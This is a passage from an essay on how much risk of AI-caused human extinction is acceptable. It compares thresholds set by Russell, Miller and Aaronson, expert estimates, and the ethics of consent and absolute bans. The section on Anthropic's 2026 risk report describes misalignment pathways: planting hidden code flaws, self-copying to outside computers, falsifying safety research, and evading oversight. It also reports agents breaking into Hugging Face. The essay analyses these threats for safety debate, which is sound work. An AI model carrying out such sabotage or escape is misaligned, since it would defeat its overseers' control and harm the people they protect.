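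Two years earlier, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell gave no number but attributed the danger to developers' inability to ensure "with absolute certainty" that their systems stay safe. He admitted that "safe" was too ill-defined to be a legal requirement, and made the much milder practical proposal that developers at least prove their systems will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He wrote that a system could pass and still cause harm. More recently, in remarks to NDTV, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

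Russell speaks of certainty but means a very small probability, so he is making the negligible-risk claim. His threshold is still far stricter than any that the aeroplane or taxi comparison could support.

### Higher limits, from one in 10,000 upwards

In a 2024 online discussion, Joseph Miller, who campaigns with PauseAI, was asked below what level of risk he would be happy to resume AI development. He answered that about a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model would be acceptable given the benefits. He guessed that GPT-5 carried roughly that risk, so he would have let OpenAI release it and then stop. The benefit he cared about most was help against other threats to humanity's survival. He would have accepted a higher risk if there were a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics, for example, although he expected AI to increase such threats before it reduced them.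 He also thought curing ageing was worth some risk.

Miller was speaking for himself, and he said PauseAI does not require its members to share his views. Still, his answer shows that a person can campaign with a group that demands "provably safe AI" and have a threshold well above zero.

A critic called the answer "wild". A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, and the critic doubted that a single model could be worth that. Someone else replied that any choice between threats to all of humanity involves enormous numbers of lives on both sides. This reply seems right to me, but incomplete.

 

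About 61 million people died in 2023, so 800,000 is roughly five days' worth of deaths worldwide. Someone who believes that AI will cure most diseases may think getting the cures a week sooner justifies that many deaths, but people who doubt this will see no benefit to offset them.

Another participant thought 800,000 was far too low, because a model that might kill everyone might also kill only a hundred million people. This commenter used a statistical curve that describes deaths in wars and arrived at 67.6 million expected deaths. The reasoning is sound, but the curve is unsuitable because it has a minimum, here 25.3 million. Using it implies that releasing the model is certain to kill at least that many people, which Miller plainly did not believe.

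Other participants disagreed with Miller about the size of the risk. One put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1% and called that unacceptably high. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and humanity has survived, but this doesn't settle which estimate was right, because both made survival by far the most likely outcome.

Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, that his "Faust parameter" "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. This was the risk he would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang and the nature of consciousness. The figure doesn't apply to AI development in general, and a person who cared less about physics might refuse the exchange however small the risk.

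Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He explained in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was not, but he also gave a figure of around 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. His estimate left no margin below the most risk he said he might accept. One reader had already argued that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%, in which case Aaronson's own threshold would require him to oppose the technology.

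A sceptic of pausing in the discussion with Miller set a much higher bar than Aaronson's 2%, and would be content with a pause if the chance of doom were above one in three. The sceptic called this an off-the-cuff response and doubted that p(doom) was the right quantity, since the case for pausing depends on how much a pause would improve the odds. A pause might also be more useful later, when the dangerous systems are closer. The post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues instead that a pause can make sense even if the risk is "only" 5%. A reader replied that even at 5% they would wait for signs of imminent danger.

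A small online poll asked effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, at what p(doom) it becomes unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people responded, so the result is largely anecdotal. The organiser answered 80%, but counted a bloodless takeover by a benevolent AI as doom and thought it the most likely kind. About four in five of the 21 people who answered a separate question on definitions did not count loss of control as doom.

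One reader objected to asking for an acceptable p(doom) at all, arguing that it amounts to asking what share of the world's population the respondent is willing to kill on average, and that a million deaths and a billion deaths are both monstrous answers. This reader came closer than anyone else in these discussions to meaning zero, but made an exception for extreme values and objected partly to people taking the gamble on everyone else's behalf.

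| Who | Highest risk accepted | What the figure covers | Expected deaths if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic of pausing | About 1 in 3 | Doom, in total | 2.7 billion |
| Aaronson | Perhaps 1 in 50 | Existential catastrophe, in exchange for answers to the greatest questions | 160 million |
| Effective altruists' poll (median) | Just under 1 in 100 | Doom from developing AGI | 80 million |
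| Miller | About 1 in 10,000 | Extinction, per new GPT model | 800,000 per model |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Extinction, per year | 8 to 80 per year |
| Häggström | Not stated; far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below 1 in 10 | Extinction | Not applicable |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Miller's limit applies to each new model and Russell's to each year. But Russell's and Aaronson's limits are far apart whatever units are used. Over a century, Russell's looser limit adds up to about one in a million, which is 20,000 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%.

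### What the polls have asked

64% of Americans told the Future of Life Institute that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. We can infer almost nothing from this about how much risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of extinction, someone who would accept one in a million and someone who would accept none could all choose that answer, because scientists do not currently agree that superintelligence would be safe by any of those standards.

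The wording also fits accepting some risk better than accepting none. People call lifts and vaccines safe while knowing that both occasionally kill someone. Somebody who rejected every nonzero risk would also have to oppose development permanently, but the word "until" allows it to go ahead eventually.

An opponent of pausing has argued that people would answer such polls differently if pollsters told them that AI would probably save their lives and their relatives' lives by curing most diseases, and that the risk of extinction was very low, "for example, 1-2%". This opponent had no data for the claim, and everyone refuses a 1% risk in Häggström's taxi example. But polls about a ban rarely present the benefit and the risk together.

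A better poll would describe both and randomly vary the risk, so that some respondents consider one chance in ten and others one in a billion. The public's threshold would be the risk at which a majority switched from refusing to accepting. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public for a maximum acceptable probability of AI-caused extinction, either in this way or directly. Russell's testimony that people would accept about one in 100 million per year is therefore his own inference. Even a well-designed poll might not produce a stable answer, because people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked.

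### What the slogan gains and costs

"No chance is acceptable" is short, and people can understand it without a definition of doom or a time horizon. It also protects the speaker, because opponents can convert any threshold above zero into a number of deaths. When Miller gave a number and his reasons for it, a critic immediately converted it into 800,000 deaths. A published limit also gives companies a target, and a developer whose estimate is just below it can claim to have met it, although nobody can check the estimate.

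Taking "zero" literally causes trouble when somebody asks about a one-in-a-billion risk. Campaigners who would accept that risk have to admit that the slogan was an exaggeration, while those who wouldn't have to explain why people may cross the street, which Häggström guesses carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Either answer shifts the discussion from a 10% risk, which hardly anyone would defend, to a tiny one that most people wouldn't worry about. That shift hurts the movement, because its best evidence is that experts give such high estimates.

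Russell's "100,000 to a million times too dangerous" is nearly as memorable, and the question about one in a billion doesn't undermine it. But nobody knows how to show that a system meets a limit of one in 100 million per year, so for now his limit would forbid everything that a limit of zero would. The two limits would differ in practice only if safety research made great progress. Russell told Whitworth that he thinks a superintelligent and safe system "can be done", by a long and difficult path that the industry is not following. His limit would allow a developer who completed that path to proceed.

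## Does the case for stopping need zero tolerance, or only high estimates?

High estimates are enough to make the case for stopping. Someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% and would accept at most 2% has to oppose building the technology. Supporters of zero tolerance reach the same conclusion without an estimate, because they consider any chance too high.

Both arguments use the rule "stop if *p* > *t*", where *p* is the probability that a project causes human extinction if its developers go ahead, and *t* is the acceptable-risk threshold. People who make the high-estimate argument defend a large *p* and accept the *t* that an ordinarily cautious person would choose. People who make the zero-tolerance argument set *t* at zero, so the rule becomes "stop if *p* > 0". Since nobody can show that *p* is exactly zero, they can ignore the size of *p*. The benefits of AI affect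 only *t*, because people usually accept more risk for a larger reward.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The best-known defence of a large *p* is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding, everyone will die.

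Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and engineers can read those numbers but can't tell from them what goals the system has. Good scores don't reveal the goals either, because many different goals would produce the same scores in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to miss its developers' intentions in some unpredictable way. Their precedent is evolution, which favoured humans who liked energy-rich food, and those humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals missed in this way would have other uses for the matter and energy that humans depend on, and would win any conflict over them. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over,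 but the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do it.

Critics can attack any of these steps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026 where Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put to Soares the objection that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. That would help a great deal if a system that understands human values also adopts them, but a system could understand them without adopting them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's values without sharing them.

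Many readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book will conclude that the risk is real but only a few percent. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is "far beyond the threat level you would need" to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. Here they argue that the acceptable risk, *t*, is well below 5%, rather than that the probability of extinction, *p*, is high. This is much easier to defend, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A reader can therefore reject most of the book and still accept its conclusion. The argument doesn't require *t* to be zero, because a 5% risk would also exceed a threshold of 1%.

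Yudkowsky and Soares also dislike single p(doom) figures. A person may give a high figure because he or she believes the world cannot prevent the catastrophe, or believes it could but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people will mistake the second belief for the first and give up.

Their complaint matters for the rule because *p* has to be the risk *if developers go ahead*. PauseAI's list of p(doom) values puts its founder, Joep Meindertsma, at about 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Suppose, for illustration, that this 60% combines a 50% chance of a pause that saves everyone with a 10% chance of survival without one. If nobody pauses, doom accounts for 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 80%. The number to compare with *t* is therefore 80%, twice the one on the list.

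### Current estimates

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate, above 10% for extinction within a decade, is among the most precisely stated. According to Axios, Hubinger added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. In an essay for TIME that October, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a figure of about 50%. Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25% covers more than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome and Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

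The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a 2024 statement in which Geoffrey Hinton put the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", well above his usual 10% to 20%. Both figures exceed any threshold that a cautious person would choose, so which one is used makes little difference to the case for stopping.

Estimates can depend more on how the outcome is defined than on who is estimating. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same period. The second figure is more than double the first because it covers a wider range of outcomes. Estimates can also change quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to more than 80% in the two years to 2023. By September 2026 Christiano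 was describing the risk in words rather than numbers, warning in Semafor of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The large surveys of AI researchers are now mostly of historical interest. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. In the 2022 survey, 48% of 738 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. The second result is more useful than a median for applying the rule, because each person compares their own *p* with their own *t*. If all the respondents took "extremely bad" to mean extinction and had a threshold of 2%, nearly half had reason in 2022 to oppose going ahead.

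### Where the two arguments part

The table below applies the rule to four estimates. The nonzero thresholds are Scott Aaronson's 2%, Joseph Miller's one in 10,000 and the looser end of Stuart Russell's range. Miller set his threshold per model and Russell set his per year, but here every figure is the chance of extinction from a single decision to go ahead.

| Estimate (*p*) | *t* = 2% | *t* = 1 in 10,000 | *t* = 1 in 100 million | *t* = zero |
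|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 10% | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 1% | Go ahead | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in a million | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |

At an estimated extinction risk of 10% or 50%, the case for stopping does not need zero tolerance, because both figures exceed every threshold in the table. Hubinger and Irving would both have to stop even with Aaronson's threshold, which is the loosest. Most of the well-known estimates are between 10% and 50%.

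The arguments lead to different conclusions at the bottom left of the table. At 1%, Aaronson's threshold allows a person to proceed and Miller's does not, although people with either threshold would call themselves cautious. At one in a million, Miller would also proceed, but Russell and supporters of zero tolerance would still stop. The columns for one in 100 million and zero are identical, and would differ only if an estimate fell to one in 100 million or lower. Justifying a ban on a one-in-a-million risk therefore requires a very strict threshold, but not a threshold of zero.

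### A test case: Anthropic's models of July 2026

A real assessment of low risk shows the difference between the zero-tolerance argument and the high-estimates argument better than hypothetical ones do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

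The danger here is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by falsifying safety research results, and so makes great harm more likely later. This includes harms short of extinction, so the chance of extinction by this route should be even lower.

A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how Anthropic reaches its rating. The company lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code to benefit a later model, or copying itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, it then asks how likely the problem is, how much harm would follow and whether staff would catch it in time. Most of the answers depend on the claim that the models probably can't undermine oversight in secret. Anthropic hasn't seen serious sabotage, which is good evidence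 that none is happening if this claim is true, but means little otherwise. The company also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from these models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought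 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

In November, METR published a second review, on a different danger, that of AI automating AI research. This time Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

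Someone who relies on high estimates can accept all this and let people keep using the July models, provided that "low" means a probability below their threshold. They would still oppose building much stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about superintelligence, and they would expect weaker systems that cause no catastrophe to come first. METR's reasoning even helps the case for stopping. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to be dangerous, that protection will disappear as developers make them more capable.

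On this view, Anthropic is restricting the wrong thing, because it does not plan to release Model 2 but, Axios reports, is not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model in-house also leaves much of the danger in place, since Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside customers' use than from use inside the company.

Someone also has to decide to stop before the capabilities arrive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about the latest version of the company's safety policy. Calvin says it abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risk, even if competitors did not do the same. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

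Supporters of zero tolerance would still want Anthropic to shut down the July models, including the ones that only its own staff use, because the low risk METR found is above zero. A more thorough review with the same result would not change their position.

Russell's threshold of one in 100 million leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Anthropic rates these risks in words, and nobody can compare "low" with a number that small. Reviewers who doubt that their methods would detect a higher risk cannot certify that the risk is below that threshold. "Low" may not even mean below Miller's one in 10,000.

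### What could change each side's mind

Anyone who relies on a high *p* has to revise it as the evidence changes. A reasonable estimate would fall if there were a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal numbers, or if very capable systems had a long record of never resisting correction. Bad news should raise the estimate, and in 2026 some did. Anthropic had deliberately trained badly misaligned models and found their misbehaviour easy to spot, which it took as a sign that it would notice the same problem in its ordinary models. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company became less confident of this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

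Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views of the risk. The experts fell into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. They disagreed about the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Researchers can partly test the statement by checking whether AI systems resist being turned off, so experiments could in principle bring the two camps closer together.

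Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better. That may be right, but people who already fear extinction are also more likely to read about it. The sample is also weak. One in ten of those invited replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

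Arguments alone can move *p* a long way. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after roughly an hour of talk and questions. The median estimate, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Still, it is a little worrying for the high-estimate argument that newcomers' estimates moved so much in an evening without any new experiment.

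Evidence that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction cannot persuade a supporter of zero tolerance, unless it proves that extinction is impossible. Otherwise, only an argument about the tolerated probability, *t*, could do that, such as a moral argument that some risks are permissible. This makes the position very stable, since ten years without a disaster would not weaken it. But its supporters have no use for safety research, because no result short of that proof would satisfy them, and a developer who wanted to satisfy them would have no reason to fund any.

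### People who distrust the numbers

Hinton, whose estimate campaigners constantly quote, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The researchers writing in Scientific American doubted that forecasts of extinction by 2100, often between 0% and 10%, are much use for policy.

An argument that rests on high estimates can survive this, because applying the rule only requires knowing whether the true *p* is above or below *t*. With a threshold of one in 10,000, an estimate of 10% could be almost a thousand times too high and the answer would still be to stop. With Aaronson's threshold of 2%, the answer changes if that estimate is five times too high. So lowering the threshold protects the case for stopping against overestimates long before the threshold reaches zero.

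Doubting the experts also lowers *p* less than one might expect. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the people saying 10% are right, and that otherwise the risk is nil, should estimate the risk at a tenth of 10%, or 1%. This is below Aaronson's threshold but a hundred times above Miller's. A thorough sceptic can reply that the one-in-ten is another made-up number. The rule can't be applied without an estimate, so the dispute then becomes one about the burden of proof.

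Zero tolerance seems better suited than high estimates to persuading sceptics, because it only requires them to accept that the probability is above zero. But it probably persuades few of them. Someone who thinks AI extinction is science fiction will grant that the chance isn't strictly zero, say the same about many other imagined disasters, and ask why this one deserves a ban.

### Why campaigns use both

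PauseAI's list places experts' estimates among comparisons such as a gunshot wound to the chest, one trigger pull of Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumps, to show that *p* is alarmingly high. The page then ends by asking readers, whatever their p(doom), to help stop AI companies from gambling with everyone's future, which implies that the exact numbers don't matter much. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a similar approach more carefully. It collects experts' probabilities, expresses doubt that they are close to reality, and asks readers to treat them as reports of an emergency. That is consistent if the threshold for acceptable risk is low enough, because even badly wrong estimates can then be on the same side of it.

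Mixing the arguments makes sense for a coalition. High estimates get attention, and the argument about gambling lets someone who puts the risk at 5% campaign alongside someone who puts it at 99% without first settling who is right. People in the top two rows of the table want the same thing, so the mix works as long as nearly everyone in the movement is in those rows.

PauseAI and Stop AI start to disagree over systems like Anthropic's July models. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI alone, which is a judgement about the probability of extinction (*p*), whereas Stop AI would have governments destroy the general-purpose models.

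## Would it be wrong to impose any chance of extinction on everyone?

A company that puts everyone at risk of extinction needs a very good justification, but it is hard to show that imposing even the smallest risk is wrong. People who hold the moral reading of the slogan could defend it by counting expected deaths, by pointing out that nobody asked the people at risk, by appealing to an absolute ban on killing, or by ranking humanity's survival above every other good. Counting expected deaths leads to a very strict threshold, but one still above zero. The other arguments can support a threshold of zero, but only with premises that would also forbid much that campaigners accept.

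### Counting expected deaths

This argument assumes that extinction would kill about eight billion people, that the badness of a risk is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, and that it is wrong to impose a risk if the expected deaths outnumber the lives the project saves. On these assumptions, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has 8,000 expected deaths, so it would be wrong unless it saved at least 8,000 lives.

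If *B* is the number of lives a project is expected to save, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is

*t* = *B* / 8,000,000,000.

The acceptable extinction risk is at most one in a million for a model that saves 8,000 people, one in 100 million for one that saves 80, and one in eight billion for one that saves a single person. Benefits other than saved lives would raise these limits. The threshold *t* is zero only when *B* is zero, so the argument supports zero tolerance only for a technology with no benefits.

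Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If extinction prevents all those lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. The model that saves 8,000 people would then have to be about a million times safer, with a risk below one in 1.25 trillion. Bostrom's larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or run human minds on computers, and some are so large that even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. The threshold approaches zero as the assumed future population grows, but it stays above zero for any finite population.

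Counting future people makes the argument more contentious, because someone who never exists has not been killed, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss. It also makes ordinary benefits almost irrelevant. A new medicine might save a million lives, but lowering the risk of extinction from some other cause by one in a million would save 10 billion by the same reckoning. The argument then becomes a comparison between extinction risks with the model and without it, which is close to the no-increase claim.

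Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously in moral decisions, but he now thinks it is an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because the people in danger include everyone alive now, perhaps by 2030. He seems right, since eight billion deaths are enough to justify a threshold for acceptable risk far below the risks experts estimate.

### Consent

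Many people who object to AI companies putting their lives at risk would still object if the risk were smaller, because nobody asked them. They argue that it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent, that developers of advanced AI impose such a risk on everyone, and that hardly anyone has agreed to it.

The usual version of the principle is narrower. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering*, which discusses proposals to alter the climate deliberately, cites the view that imposing *significant* risks on people without their consent is wrong unless something justifies it. An argument for zero tolerance has to drop the word "significant", which is what allows people to drive past pedestrians without first asking each of them.

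Häggström discusses geoengineering because it would also affect nearly everyone on the planet. He asks whether informed consent, the rule that lets a patient refuse an operation after a doctor explains its risks, could govern technologies on that scale. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, on whose work Häggström draws, sees a dilemma in extending this rule to large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal among eight billion stops the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. If people have no veto, the term "informed consent" is misleading, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

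Wong finds further obstacles to consent. It is impractical to ask every affected person, and future generations cannot answer. Scientists cannot properly inform people about effects they do not understand themselves, and agreement is hardly voluntary when people cannot opt out. These obstacles also apply to superintelligence.

Looser kinds of consent do not help much. *Implied consent* is agreement inferred from what people do or fail to do. A person who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to risk other people's lives, so an AI company cannot claim this kind of consent by pointing to its millions of customers. *Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if asked fairly. Working that out requires knowing how much risk reasonable people would accept, which is the original question about the threshold. Wong also mentions *group consent*, in which a community agrees as a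 body, but notes that its moral basis is controversial.

Häggström proposes democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He thinks companies need this consent even if no catastrophe follows, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 includes a similar condition, "strong public buy-in".

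Democratic consent is a procedure for choosing a threshold, and voters could choose almost any number. A majority might accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction or insist on one in a billion. The outvoted minority would face the same danger as everyone else, and only about 4% of the people at risk would have a say in an American election. Still, a vote would answer the complaint that nobody asked the public much better than a decision by a company's board would.

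Some philosophers doubt that a refusal should be final. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden because action on the climate is lagging so badly. This argument calls for caution, since a developer who believed that AI would save humanity from something worse could also use it.

### An absolute ban on killing everyone

Some moral theories absolutely prohibit certain acts, however good the results, and killing all of humanity is as good a candidate for such a ban as any. But a ban on killing everyone does not by itself justify zero tolerance for the risk of it. Releasing an AI model that might kill everyone only carries a chance of doing what the ban forbids.

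Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examined that gap in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Their best-known example, as Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, involves two skiers heading down different slopes. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting that skier. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You do not know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

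Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three policies for such cases.

Under *zero risk tolerance*, any chance of breaking the absolute rule forbids the act. This policy forbids shooting either skier, even if you are 99.9999% sure that both are murderers. Huemer points out that a court with this policy could never convict anyone. Someone who thought breaking a promise absolutely wrong could do nothing, because any action might break a forgotten promise. A zero limit on extinction risk has much the same effect if Häggström is right that crossing a street carries some minute chance of a global catastrophe. It might even forbid a ban on AI, since governments could go to war over enforcing it.

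Zero risk tolerance also makes it hard to prefer a safer option to a more dangerous one. One way to model an absolute ban is to give the forbidden outcome a value of minus infinity. Multiplying minus infinity by any positive probability gives minus infinity, so a release with a 50% chance of extinction and one with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance are equally bad. Tarsney calls the result "Pascalian paralysis", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God.

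*Maximal risk tolerance*, at the other extreme, applies the ban only when the forbidden result is certain. A developer who was 99% sure of killing everyone could go ahead if the possible benefits in the remaining 1% of cases were large enough. Campaigners would reject this, as would almost everyone else.

The obvious compromise is a *risk threshold*, such as never shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%. If each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one, whatever you do about the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91<sup>2</sup>, or about 17%, so you may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith also imagine that you are such a good shot that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be very odd if morality allowed you to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

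Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the paradox disappears if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 9% chance of being shot while innocent, and nobody faces the combined 17%. Each skier's risk is below the threshold, so on this view you may shoot both.

This works for skiers but not for extinction. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and two companies each release a model with a risk of 0.9 in a million. Both models endanger the same eight billion people, so each person faces a risk of about 1.8 in a million. Each person can then object to the two releases together but not to either one alone, so the paradox returns. Huemer notes that the individual-based reply fails when two acts endanger the same person. He concedes that such cases are comparatively rare, but any two acts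 that risk human extinction endanger the same people.

Huemer's stronger objection is that considering each person's complaint separately leaves out how many people are in danger. In his example, a soldier can end a just war either by shooting an enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer. Each city contains a million non-combatants. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each non-combatant in the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

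The equivalent for AI is a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk is the same as in a lottery that kills 8,000 people at random. It is also small, about the risk of dying that the average person ran every 70 minutes in 2023. If only individual complaints count, each person has a minor one, and the end of humanity adds nothing to it. The reply by Aboodi and colleagues therefore preserves the threshold by leaving out what makes extinction seem special.

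A simpler fix is to set one limit on the total risk from all developers, so that each release uses up part of it. Huemer considers a similar rule for criminal trials and finds it absurd, because the proof a jury needs would depend on how many people other juries had already convicted. A shared limit seems less absurd for extinction, because each model puts the same eight billion people at risk, whereas each defendant has a separate claim to a fair trial.

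The threshold also needs a justification. Critics ask why an act should be permitted at a risk of 27% but forbidden at 28%. Tarsney offers a principled answer based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Painting dominates going to the game if there is at least a 50% chance that you made the promise, but not if the chance is lower. In simple cases, then, this principle forbids an act only if the act is at least as likely as not to break the rule.

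Nobody would accept a 49% chance of extinction on that basis. Tarsney presents the figure as the least caution a rational person must show, and leaves room for stricter rules. He also says that when a person is very unsure how well things will turn out whatever they choose, the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero, though it never reaches it. He admits it is difficult to explain why more serious prohibitions should have stricter limits without going back to weighing harms and benefits.

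In traditional ethics, many defenders of absolute bans on killing apply them only to *intentional* killing. On this view, a pilot may not bomb civilians to frighten the enemy, but may sometimes bomb a military target while foreseeing that some civilians will die. AI companies do not intend to kill anyone, so campaigners who rely on an absolute ban need one that covers unintended deaths. Such a ban would restrict much more of ordinary life.

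Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give usable guidance if people ignore sufficiently small chances of breaking a rule. An absolutist who accepts this no longer demands that the risk of causing extinction be zero, only that it be negligible.

### Survival before everything else

Ranking survival above all other goods also leads to a very strict limit. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. People who rank survival this way choose the option with the lowest extinction risk and consider health, wealth and knowledge only to break ties. The argument for it is that no number of cures or comforts could make up for the loss of humanity, so no number of them can justify making that loss more likely.

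Unlike an absolute ban, this ranking applies to humanity's total risk of extinction from all causes. It would forbid a model that cured cancer but raised that risk by one in a trillion. It would also require people to build a model that lowered the risk by one in a trillion but killed a million people. Campaigners may welcome the first result, but presumably not the second. Lexical priority supports the strictest form of the no-increase claim, but it does not imply the exact-zero claim.

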